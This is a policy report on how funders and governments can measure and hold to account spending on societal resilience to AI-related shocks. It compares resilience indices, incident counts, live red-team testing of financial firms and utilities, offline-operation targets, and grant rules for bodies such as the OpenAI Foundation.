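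The *Global Labour Resilience Index 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Whiteshield, comes closer to measuring resilience because it covers how well labour markets withstand pressure. However, it combines pressure from AI with pressure from the breakup of world trade, so a country's score could improve because its exporters found new markets, even if its workers were no better protected against automation.

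### Monitoring and incident counts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a societal resilience team, but it has not published a resilience score. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes the team's plans to map where people use advanced AI, study who is most at risk, develop risk indicators, and test which safeguards work. The team acknowledges that nobody has reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI and what effects this has.

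AISI's work so far seems to concern AI more than society's defences. In March 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, to find out what tasks people give the agents (AISI 2026). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how well models perform on tasks such as simplified versions of copying themselves to other computers. Both help funders judge whether the threat has grown since a programme began, but neither can show whether hospitals or banks have become harder to disrupt.

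Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, come closest to recording outcomes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority. Incident records are still far from guiding national policy, at least in Australia, where Gandhi and colleagues found no documented government use of them.

Incident counts have the same problem as counts of COVID-19 deaths, because places that look harder find more. Suppose a country has 80 serious incidents in a year and people report half of them, so the database records 40. The next year, a resilience programme cuts the true number to 60 and raises the reporting rate to 80 percent, so the database records 48. Incidents have fallen by a quarter, but the recorded count has risen by a fifth. A company or government could also lower the count by discouraging reports, without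 preventing any incidents. Counts are more useful if the database also records how long each disruption lasted and what it cost, because recovery is part of resilience and a long outage is harder to hide.

### How the measures do on the four tests

| Measure | What it concerns | Baseline | Sensitivity to spending | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAF for countries | Resilience | One country, no standard for "enough" | Good for some indicators, none for others | Depends on the data source |
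| SCAF for companies | What a company discloses | One company | Only if the company publishes what it did | Low |
| IMF index | Readiness to adopt AI | 174 countries, for 2023 | Very low | Moderate, since other bodies supply the data |
| Oxford Insights index | Mainly government readiness to use AI | Yearly scores | Unclear for resilience | Low, if it rewards published strategies |
| Labour resilience index | Workers and firms, under AI and trade pressure | Yes, but for mixed causes | Unclear for AI | Unclear |
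| AISI's monitoring | How people use AI and what it can do | Yes, for the threat | None, since it tracks AI | Not relevant yet |
| Incident databases | Recorded harm | Weak, because reporting changes | Good only if reporting stays constant | Low, where reporting is voluntary |

The national indices have the best baselines but are the least useful to a funder for measuring resilience. SCAF is the only one that directly concerns a country's resilience to AI misuse, and its indicators vary in usefulness. The best is probably the share of Australian government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices, which was 15 percent. That is a clear starting point, training and new equipment could raise it within a few years, and 100 percent has an obvious meaning. How easily it could be gamed depends on who checks the practices. Infant mortality, by contrast, would barely respond to anything a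 resilience funder is likely to buy.

Nobody appears to have checked any of these measures against how countries or companies fared in a shock involving AI. The IMF checked its source data and tried another averaging method, which shows that its score is stable but not that it predicts anything. Simons and colleagues propose comparing companies' coverage of each indicator with the number and severity of their AI incidents. Researchers could try something similar for countries without waiting for an AI disaster. The faulty software update of July 2024 hit many countries on the same day, so researchers could compare each country's losses with earlier data on its coping capacity. One event could not validate a framework, but it might reveal indicators that are unrelated to coping.

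### A general framework with a column for each threat

Gandhi and colleagues aim to assess a society's overall resilience to advanced AI, but they organise almost all of their indicators by threat. They choose indicators by working out how a particular attack would cause harm, and they say that anyone applying the framework needs evidence about which risks are likely and severe. General resilience spending is meant to help when that evidence is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also pairs each of its examples with a risk. For instance, it pairs human approval steps with problems of reliability and control.

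Organising by threat has a real advantage, because readers can apply their own weights and easily notice omissions such as loss of control.

The disadvantage is that broad measures can go uncounted. Gandhi and colleagues mention that the 2024 software update disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police and cost more than A$1 billion. The disruption was neither a cyberattack nor a biological attack, and the framework has no indicator for manual fallbacks, so spending on them might not be counted.

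Grants can least affect the indicators that apply to every threat, such as national income and the quality of the public service. A funder who used the framework to show results would therefore be drawn towards indicators for specific threats, such as the number of trained hospitals, which a programme can change. Over time, that could turn a general budget into a set of threat-specific ones without anyone deciding that this was a better use of the money.

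One solution would be to add rows for critical functions, as Bakkensen and colleagues suggested for natural disasters. For example, a row could record how many hours a hospital can operate without its network. Gandhi and colleagues say users can adapt their framework to sectors, so such rows would fit. But these rows would not capture every harm. AISI's team also worries about emotional dependence on chatbots, which could hurt a great many people without interrupting any service.

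## Can resilience be tested instead of scored?

Organisations can test many parts of resilience directly. A hospital can disconnect its network for an afternoon and count how many patients it still treats, and a bank can pay people to break into its systems. Such tests show how one organisation coped with a staged shock, while a resilience index only estimates how a place would cope. UK financial regulators have run such tests for more than ten years, and cybersecurity agencies in several countries now want water and power companies to run them too.

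### The resilience curve

A common way to measure performance through a shock comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 the engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed plotting how well a system works over time, as a percentage of normal. If Q(t) is the performance at time t, the total loss is the area between the curve and the 100 percent line:

Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from the moment of the shock until full recovery

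Suppose an attack cuts a water utility's output to 40 percent of normal, and output recovers steadily over 10 days. The loss is the area of a triangle 60 points high and 10 days wide, which is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days. A second utility's output falls to 60 percent and recovers steadily over 5 days, so its loss is ½ × 40 × 5 = 100. One day of normal output is 100 percentage-point-days, so the first utility loses three days' worth of water and the second loses one.

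The curve lets a funder compare very different projects. If the first utility bought backup pumps so that service fell only to 70 percent, but recovery still took 10 days, it would lose 150. If it instead trained repair crews so that recovery took 5 days, but service still fell to 40 percent, it would also lose 150. Both projects halve the loss, so the cheaper one is the better buy.

The calculation is the same whether a flood, a criminal or a faulty AI system caused the shock, so a funder can measure lost water without having foreseen the cause. This is useful for AI because, Jackson argues, people are adding it to systems that are already too complex for anyone to foresee how their failures will interact.

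### How much disruption is too much

A single figure for the loss may not show how bad the worst days were. A city with no water for three days loses 300 percentage-point-days, the same as a city whose supply drops to 90 percent for 30 days. The first city might have to evacuate its hospitals, while the second could probably manage by banning the use of garden hoses.

UK financial regulators ask when a disruption becomes intolerable. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and payment firms, describes the approach in *Operational resilience* (2026). Each firm identifies its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption that would not cause that harm. Firms can add other measures, such as the number of customers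 affected.

For example, a bank might decide that it must restore salary payments within 24 hours. It would then map the systems, staff and suppliers that the payments depend on, and test whether it could meet that deadline in a severe but plausible scenario, such as losing its main data centre. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete this mapping and testing, and they must reassess themselves every year.

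A year after the deadline, the FCA reported that firms had done significant work. Many had invested in standby data centres and backups that nobody can alter, and some had tested their suppliers more rigorously, occasionally in joint exercises. But it recognised that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

This is fairly good evidence that the rules changed what firms spent money on, though it doesn't show by how much. In 2025, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare had outages, and Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op suffered serious cyberattacks. Some firms would probably have bought better backups after these incidents even without the rules. The FCA also based its findings on the firms' own assessments, and investment in backups shows only that recovery should be faster.

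In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set a tolerance for the financial system as a whole, deciding that it should be able to make payments on the day they are due. But the committee accepted that after some incidents, trying to recover by the end of the day could do more harm than missing the deadline. If an attacker has corrupted a bank's records, for instance, restarting payments quickly might spread the errors to other banks. The Bank later reported that a 2022 stress test had reinforced the committee's view.

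This complicates the claim that the measure does not depend on the cause. The loss is the same whatever caused it, but the best response may depend on the cause. A bank that always restored payments by midnight would score well in a test of power cuts but might do real damage by doing the same after a cyberattack.

### Testing with a real attack

Threat-led testing involves a real attempt to break in, whereas an impact tolerance exercise can be a discussion around a table. Under the UK's CBEST programme, specialist companies first study who might attack a particular firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, while regulators follow the results. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. CBEST has run since 2014, so it has had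 more time to produce findings.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 of these tests, run on some of the most closely regulated companies in the UK. The testers often got in through ordinary mistakes. Some firms had not installed security updates, and some had weak passwords or stored them as readable text. Staff kept login details in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, so a tester with stolen details could persuade them to give access.

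The same document shows why self-assessment is a weak substitute for testing. The firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence, meaning how they collect and use information about attackers, and on average they scored above their targets in all four areas. In the live tests, however, firms with poorly tuned monitoring were slow to notice the attack. Both results can be true, because a firm can know a great deal about attackers and still fail to spot one, but anyone who saw only the self-assessments would have been reassured.

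The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found a sharper contrast between two organisations that had asked it to test them. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how CISA's testers took over several workstations at the first organisation and moved on to other systems without its security team flagging them. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. The testers then had to start again from inside the network, as if they had already broken in, and the team still caught some of their activity.

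*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water facility did well in testing and a government body failed. The headline overstates the result, since one facility can't represent a whole sector. Water companies are among the most vulnerable operators in the United States, and one that volunteers for a test is probably better run than most. Even so, the tests found a difference that a checklist might have missed, because the government body had security alerts but failed to act on them.

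### What a pass proves

Even a good test gives limited assurance. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) concludes that no existing metric is sufficient to predict or verify how secure a computer system is. Organisations often fall back on penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but there are too few skilled testers, and results too often depend on the tester's skill and luck. Large systems cost too much to test completely.

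Luck matters less with more tests. Suppose a utility catches half of all intrusions, and a funder pays for training that should raise this to 80 percent. Catching the next intrusion would be weak evidence that the training worked, because the utility had an even chance of catching it anyway. Suppose instead that testers make 20 separate attempts, and the funder counts the training as a success if the utility catches at least 15. The utility would pass about 2 percent of the time if it still caught half of all intrusions, and about 80 percent of the time if it now caught 80 percent.

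Reaching similar error rates by waiting for catastrophes would take 1,000 years, but a testing team could finish 20 attempts within months. The main advantage of testing over counting disasters is that testers can create as many events as their budget allows. However, the funder learns only how the utility copes with testers. Real attackers may be more patient or better equipped, and may use methods the testers have not thought of.

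Researchers therefore need to check test results against real shocks, just as they need to check index scores, and they may have a chance to do so. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that Iran-linked hackers had attacked water utilities in at least 12 US states that summer. If enough of those utilities had rehearsed running without their networks, researchers could compare how long they took to restore service with how long the others took.

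### Measures for AI shocks

A funder who wants to measure resilience to AI could start with four questions about critical functions, each of which someone can already answer at least in part.

#### How quickly would anyone notice a new pathogen?

SecureBio has a baseline and a target for its turnaround time, but it reports its own times. An outside laboratory could check them by adding harmless but unfamiliar genetic material to some of the samples, without telling the staff which ones, and timing how long they took to report it. This would also test whether SecureBio noticed the material, which turnaround time does not measure. To test whether health officials acted on the warning, a fuller exercise would send the result to a health department and continue timing until someone made a decision.

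#### How quickly do operators fix known flaws?

AI can help attackers find and use software flaws faster, so operators have less time to install fixes. According to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*, the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have urged organisations to speed up. They added that boards need to be confident their security controls will work in a real incident, and that having controls is not enough.

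Operators can record the date they install each fix, and a security agency can check some of this from outside by scanning systems connected to the internet. The funder has to choose the statistic carefully. Suppose nine hospitals install a fix in 2 days and a tenth takes 200. The median of 2 days hides the late hospital, and the average of about 22 days isn't close to the time any of them took. The share of hospitals still exposed after, say, a week would be more useful, because attackers look for hospitals that haven't installed the fix.

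#### How long can a utility run offline?

This measure is the furthest developed, because governments have started to set targets for it. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to keep critical services going for three months with their vital systems cut off from the internet and all other networks. CISA began a programme under the same name in May 2026 with a looser goal of operating safely in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

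The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide written with CISA and other agencies, explains how to choose the level of service. An operator identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and works out their needs in physical units, such as megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day. A target in these units is better than a general promise to be resilient because an engineer can check it with a meter.

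Suppose a utility that normally supplies 50 million gallons a day decides that its critical customers need 20 million. It has enough treatment chemicals for 25 days, enough generator fuel for 12, and enough trained staff to work the pumps by hand for 40. It can therefore run offline for 12 days. Doubling its stock of chemicals would not change that, but tripling its stock of fuel would let it run for 25 days, until the chemicals ran out. A funder with only a resilience score might well have paid for the chemicals.

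A utility won't isolate a city's water network for three months as a test. It would disconnect its systems for a day or a weekend and calculate from its stocks how much longer it could run. Short tests can mislead, though. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, who warned that operators "just don't know" until they test the whole system.

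Systems depend on each other in ways that their operators have forgotten, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems at once. If two pumping stations are each other's backup, both would pass if tested separately but fail if isolated together. Its guide also lists less obvious dependencies, such as control systems that get the time from the office network.

The same problem exists between organisations. The Directorate warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for fuel, chemicals, repair firms and emergency specialists. If ten utilities all plan to buy extra fuel from a supplier that can serve only three, each can pass its own test, but seven will still run out. Only an exercise that covers the whole region would reveal this, and no single utility has much reason to pay for one.

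CISA officials said in September 2026 that the agency and its partners abroad were assessing whether organisations could isolate and recover their systems, and would turn the lessons into guidance. In October CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that "measurable, demonstrable" accountability for keeping essential services running was central to the programme, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. He announced tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis. These could show that two utilities are counting on the same fuel, but not whether a valve still turns by hand.

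#### What keeps working when an AI provider fails?

Organisations that hand work to AI take on the risk that the AI stops working. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

Such a company could test itself by turning the AI off. Suppose an insurer's AI agents process 1,000 claims a day. With the agents off, its staff process 300 claims on the first day, 500 on the second and 700 on the third, when the test ends. On the resilience curve, the insurer loses 70 + 50 + 30 = 150 percentage-point-days, or a day and a half of claims. If it repeats the test a year later and loses 250, its staff have probably forgotten how to do the work or left. The insurer would then be less resilient, even if its AI provider were just as reliable as before.

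The nearest existing test covers the cloud companies that many AI services run on. Throughout 2026, the Bank of England is using its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* to examine what would happen if a cloud provider and other suppliers failed, and it will publish the findings in summer 2027. The scenario matters for AI because an insurer that keeps a second AI provider as a fallback might find that both run in the same data centres.

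| Measure | Who could check it | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Days to detect a new pathogen | An outside laboratory, with disguised samples | SecureBio's own baseline of 14 days and target of 3 |
| Share of operators still exposed a week after a fix | Operators, and agencies that scan from outside | Government advice to install fixes faster |
| Days offline at a set level of service | CISA and its partners, or engineers whom a funder hires | Australia's three-month goal, CISA's first assessments |
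| Service kept when an AI provider fails | The user's regulator | A UK test of cloud and supplier failure, due to report in 2027 |

### Somebody has to choose the scenario

General resilience is supposed to help against unforeseen threats, but an exercise can only rehearse threats that people have thought of. Whoever writes the scenario chooses which threats it covers, so the test may be as narrow as a threat-specific programme.

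The UK's pandemic planning illustrates the danger. In 2016, the government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. Its planners concentrated on how hospitals and other services would cope with large numbers of sick people, and much less on stopping the infection from spreading. When COVID-19 arrived, the country needed mass testing and contact tracing, which it had hardly rehearsed.

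One way to test resilience is to write scenarios that specify what people lose but not why. CISA asks operators to prepare for losing the internet, phones, cloud services or outside suppliers. An operator who can manage that is protected even against causes nobody thought of. There are also far fewer possible losses than possible causes, so a planner could go through electricity, communications, staff, supplies and trustworthy data in an afternoon.

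Somebody still has to choose how many things fail at once, and for how long. Andersen's description of the programme begins with each organisation judging what is "absolutely most important". The Bank of England's experience with payments also suggests that operators sometimes have to know the cause of a failure before they can respond safely. It might be sensible to test most services against losses and a few against particular attackers. The firms in CBEST already face some of both, and outside specialists rather than the firms pick the attackers.

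### Drills can flatter the people taking them

An organisation that designs its own test is likely to pass it. US states could raise their preparedness scores by lowering their targets, and UK financial firms have similar freedom. FIN, a news site for financial firms, reported in *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024) that some firms had left out services because customers could get them from competitors. That reasoning fails if the competitors use the same supplier and go down on the same day. The FCA also found that firms' tolerances varied widely.

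Weak self-assessments make this harder to catch. The law firm Covington (2026), summarising the FCA's later findings, says company boards were less able to judge the remaining risks when self-assessments were too general or lacked evidence. The FCA can read and challenge the assessments, which gives it an advantage over GAO's auditors, who could only describe the weaknesses in the states' scores. But a regulator cannot easily tell whether a 48-hour tolerance should have been 24 hours.

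The results of live tests by outsiders are harder to inflate than scores, as the CBEST findings suggest, but few organisations face such tests and many cannot afford them. Public agencies can provide some of this testing, but in the United States they seem to be doing less. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, quotes an industry group's director, who blamed "severe budget cuts". CISA is asking operators to test themselves more while offering them fewer free assessments. A philanthropic funder could probably do more good by paying independent testers to test small water utilities than by paying for another index.

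### Some capacities resist testing

Trust in government and the quality of officials' judgement probably matter a lot in a crisis. In the COVID-19 data, government effectiveness predicted death rates better than rehearsed plans did. A funder that pays only for what it can test may neglect what helps most.

Exercises can test judgement to some extent, and can reveal weaknesses that a checklist of equipment would miss. In 2024 the Bank of England ran a voluntary cyber stress test in which companies worked through a suspected attack on the system that settles transactions, then a confirmed attack, and then a longer one. According to FIN, the companies were good at modelling the scenario and responding to it, but did not fully understand the Bank's tolerance for the whole system or how their decisions could lead to financial instability.

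But people behave differently when nothing is at stake. A minister who calmly closes the schools in an exercise has not had to face angry parents, and no exercise can show how the public would react. If a government issued a false alarm to test trust, people who found out would trust it less. Officials can learn something from small real events, for example by checking how many households boil their water after a genuine warning. For most of what people mean by trust, surveys are still the best tool, despite their weaknesses.

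### Findings that nobody acts on

Testing improves safety only if someone fixes the problems it finds. The official report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that the UK's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new influenza virus spread from China. The draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge and a shortage of money. COVID-19 reached both countries before their governments had fixed many of the problems the exercises had found.

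The United States has a partial excuse, since it had only a few months between its exercise and the pandemic, while the UK had more than three years. In both countries, the people who wrote the reports could not make anyone fund the solutions.

Finance is a mildly encouraging contrast. UK financial firms had a legal deadline and a regulator who would read their assessments, and they did build standby data centres. The live test results are more mixed. FIN (2024) reported that regulators had found "continued gaps" in firms' basic defences, and the 2025 tests found basic gaps again. Firms may be ignoring their results, but it may also be that the regulators test different firms each year, that the testers have improved, or that large companies make new mistakes as quickly as they correct old ones. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the yearly summaries do not follow individual firms.

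The Bank of England recommends that firms measure repairs by how much risk they remove, not only by whether the technical work is complete. Firms should also check that each fix works in practice. The simplest way is to repeat the test attack that exposed the weakness. If testers first got in by phoning the helpdesk, they can phone again a year later and see whether staff now check their identity. A funder could ask for both results and make some of its money depend on the second.

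The United States does not yet have an obligation of this kind. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) describes a new CISA strategy that promises modernised exercises to assess readiness. The agency has given itself 180 days, or until about April 2027, to produce a plan that includes measures of success, and a year to report on progress. If those measures count exercises held, they will repeat the weakness of the preparedness grants. Counting the days that utilities kept services running offline would instead give Congress a number it never had for those grants.

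## Which funding rules would make broad resilience spending accountable, and what would they cost?

A funding rule works only if somebody can enforce it. Governments answer to voters, legislators and auditors, while foundations answer mainly to their own boards and to charity regulators. Neither has faced much pressure to show that its resilience spending works.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined each county's vote with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings.

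The president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. At the average rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness seems to have been good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Both estimates are rough. The range calculated from their published margin of error for the $7.37 figure is about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end exceeds the cost. At the time, the federal government was spending about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

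Healy and Malhotra found no clear effect on damage when they looked separately at the broadest spending, which was money meant to improve emergency response, including training and grants to emergency managers. This may be because they measured only damage to property and crops, so lives saved by a better response would not have shown up.

Voters also rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, not when it provided shared benefits such as debris clearing. General resilience spending almost always pays for shared benefits, so politicians can expect little credit for it.

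Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less money for relief, and preferred candidates who promised it. Survey respondents don't have to pay the taxes they endorse, but the paper also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

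Both findings could be right. People may want prevention but not know which politicians funded it, because prevented floods don't make the news. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, publishing simple results could help, because a governor could campaign on a claim like "Our water system can now run for 25 days without its computers."

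### What the OpenAI Foundation has to report

No voter can remove the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. These are the main ones that concern reporting, from the terms that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

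- The company must publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity.
- Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense.

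None of the 28 numbered terms requires the Foundation to publish what its grants achieved. The annual report is the company's, and the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense covers corporate changes, not grants. The attorney general could still ask about grants at the twice-yearly meetings. The attorney general also has general powers to make sure charities use their assets properly, but a grant can be a proper use of assets and still be ineffective.

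Like most US charities, the Foundation also files a yearly tax form. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the latest filing, which values the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year at about $41 million. These forms list who received money but give little information about what it achieved. For example, the previous year's grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). An outsider can't tell from the amount whether the fund accomplished anything before it disbanded. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who cautioned that the forms are badly suited to showing how far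 OpenAI's activities serve its mission.

The Foundation could publish results voluntarily, but it has published little so far. Zaremba's essay on the resilience programme describes four areas of work but gives no baseline, target or test for any of them, though he promised to share more about the strategy for each.

Critics have mostly asked for other things. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the company's compliance with the terms in September 2026, before the company had published its first annual report, which was due soon. The group complained that the Foundation was giving money away too slowly. The Foundation planned to invest $1 billion over a year, which was less than 1 percent of its assets, which the group put at close to $200 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, but that rule doesn't apply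 to the Foundation because it is legally a different kind of charity.

The Foundation has sped up its grantmaking since it announced the plan. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item from December, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. A 5 percent rule would require about $10 billion a year. That would keep the Foundation from leaving its wealth unspent, but it would not improve the grants. It might also encourage the Foundation to count more things as grants for its mission, much as NATO's members found spending to count towards their 1.5 percent target.

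The Foundation's board has the most direct power over the grants, but nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy site. They may scrutinize grants well, but outsiders have little way to tell. The Foundation would therefore have to adopt most of the rules below voluntarily and publish them, so that other people can notice if it breaks them.

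### When paying for results backfires

Paying grantees for results, the obvious rule, can do harm when their job has several parts and the funder can measure only some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this happens in a 1991 analysis of such jobs.

Suppose a charity has 100 hours to spend on a hospital's security. It can fix software flaws, which a funder can count, or help nurses and managers plan how to cope without computers, which is much harder to count. Its staff find both kinds of work equally tiring. If the funder pays a bonus for each flaw fixed, every hour moved from planning to fixing earns the charity more money for no extra effort. A charity that cares only about money will move all 100 hours to fixing flaws, even if the bonus is tiny.

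How much this matters depends on how useful the planning was. Suppose the benefit of each kind of work is 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours help most.

| Hours fixing flaws | Hours planning | Benefit from fixing | Benefit from planning | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |

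The bonus produces the worst of these results but the highest number of fixed flaws. A funder who looked only at the number of fixes would think the scheme was working very well.

The usual defence of bonuses is that people work harder for them, and in this example the bonus would have to double the charity's effort to do as much good as a flat grant. A charity on a flat grant that split its time evenly would do more good than the charity on a bonus as long as it worked more than 50 hours.

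The extreme result depends on the charity not minding which work it does. Real staff often care about doing the whole job well and would resist dropping the planning altogether. But a funder should expect some shift away from planning, and a larger one when more of the money depends on the count.

Funders can reduce the neglect of uncountable work in two ways. One is to measure a result that both countable and uncountable work improve, such as how many patients a hospital can treat during a drill. The other, which Holmström and Milgrom also discuss, is to give the two kinds of work to different people, so that those doing uncountable work can't neglect it to earn a bonus for countable work.

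### Five rules compared

The five rules below answer different criticisms, and a funder could adopt any of them separately.

| Rule | Criticism it mainly answers | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test of what counts, and ask what would happen without the grant | Relabelling | Paperwork, and applicants who exaggerate | The top score in the system for labelling climate aid |
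| Name a function, a baseline and a test date for each grant | Hard to evaluate | Time and money before work starts | UK financial firms' tolerances, SecureBio's grant |
| Pay in stages | Absorbs money without results | Risk for small grantees, and the bonus problem | VaxGen's contract, DARPA's payments after its AI contest |
| Have outsiders test the results | Hard to evaluate, and absorbs money without results | Fees, and too few skilled testers | CBEST, the smallpox campaign |
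| Cap the share for work that nobody can test | Absorbs money without results | An arbitrary limit | None that is close |

#### Ask what would have happened anyway

In climate aid, labels proved far more accurate when donors had to ask whether they would have funded the project without its climate aim. A similar question is probably worth asking about resilience spending, although applicants have a reason to answer that nothing would happen without the money.

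A funder can check whether a grant adds to a recipient's spending by comparing that spending with past budgets. Suppose a water utility spends $1 million a year of its own money on security and then receives a $500,000 grant. If its total security spending rises to $1.5 million, the whole grant is additional. If it rises to $1.2 million, the utility has used $300,000 of the grant to replace its own money, and only 40 percent of the grant is additional. The funder could require the utility to keep up its own spending, as US federal grants often do, but might have to relax this condition for a utility in financial trouble, which may need the help most.

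Funders should ask themselves the same question. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have paid, and Not For Private Gain doesn't claim to. The Foundation could largely settle such doubts by including a sentence with each published grant explaining why the company isn't paying for it.

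#### Name a function, a baseline and a date

Each grant would specify which service it protects, how well that service copes now, and when someone will check again. This rule suits broad spending because the funder doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. UK financial firms already follow a similar rule when they set impact tolerances.

Grantees, like the US states that set their own targets, will prefer easy ones. A funder could let a grantee change its target but require it to publish the old target, the new target and the raw numbers, so that readers can check the change as they could with the Nunn–Lugar scorecard.

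For harms that don't interrupt a service, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, a funder would instead have to name a group of people and measure how they are doing.

#### Pay in stages

Staged payment lets a funder withhold money if work is not delivered. When DARPA paid the teams in its AI contest to work on real software, it paid only for what they delivered. The US preparedness grants gave Congress no comparable way to withhold money.

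Holding back part of a grant until a milestone is met puts the cost mainly on grantees. Suppose a charity's project costs $1 million and has a 60 percent chance of reaching its milestone. If the funder holds back 40 percent of the grant until then, the charity will receive 84 percent of it on average. It would need a grant of about $1.19 million to break even on average, and if it missed the milestone it would still be about $286,000 short. A defence contractor can absorb that loss, but a small charity might have to close, so charities that know this will promise less.

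A gentler version would make the later payments depend on publishing the test result, whatever it is. Those payments would then give the grantee no reason to hide a failure or neglect work that the test doesn't cover. The funder could still decline to renew the grant if the results were bad. This puts less pressure on the grantee to perform well but produces more honest information, which seems a good trade while so little is known about which measures work.

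#### Use outside testers

Outside testing has the strongest record of the five rules, based on the smallpox campaign and CBEST's tests of UK financial firms. It also has the most visible cost, which matters most for small grants. If a proper test costs $15,000, it would use up almost 8 percent of a $195,000 grant, about the average in the OpenAI Foundation's first round of community grants, and 30 percent of a $50,000 grant.

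If the funder tested a random sample of one grant in ten, the average cost would fall to $1,500 per grant, and every grantee would still know it might be tested. The funder would learn how the whole programme was doing but little about most individual grants.

The funder also has to pay the testers without controlling what they report. It could do this by agreeing in advance to publish every result.

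#### Cap what nobody can test

Some useful work, such as building trust between hospitals, will fail every rule above. A funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget, say 15 percent, for such work and explain in public why it chose each project. If all of that work proved useless, the funder would lose 15 percent of its budget.

No evidence shows what the right share is. The closest precedent may be the OpenAI Foundation's community fund, which had a fixed size and made unrestricted grants, though the Foundation did not present it as a limit on untested work.

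Managers could also let the share spent on untestable projects fall from the cap towards zero if they find that testable projects produce better annual reports. A funder who believes in the untestable work should treat the cap as a minimum as well as a maximum.

### The case against demanding results

The strongest objection to these rules is that they favour familiar threats. Suppose a funder is choosing between two proposals. One would help hospitals install software fixes and could show progress within six months. The other would develop a way to recognise engineered pathogens unlike any seen before, and might produce no results for five years. A funder that must report results every year will tend to choose the hospital project, even if the pathogen work would do much more good on average. Over time the budget would move towards threats that already cause countable harm, which are also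 the ones other funders are most likely to cover.

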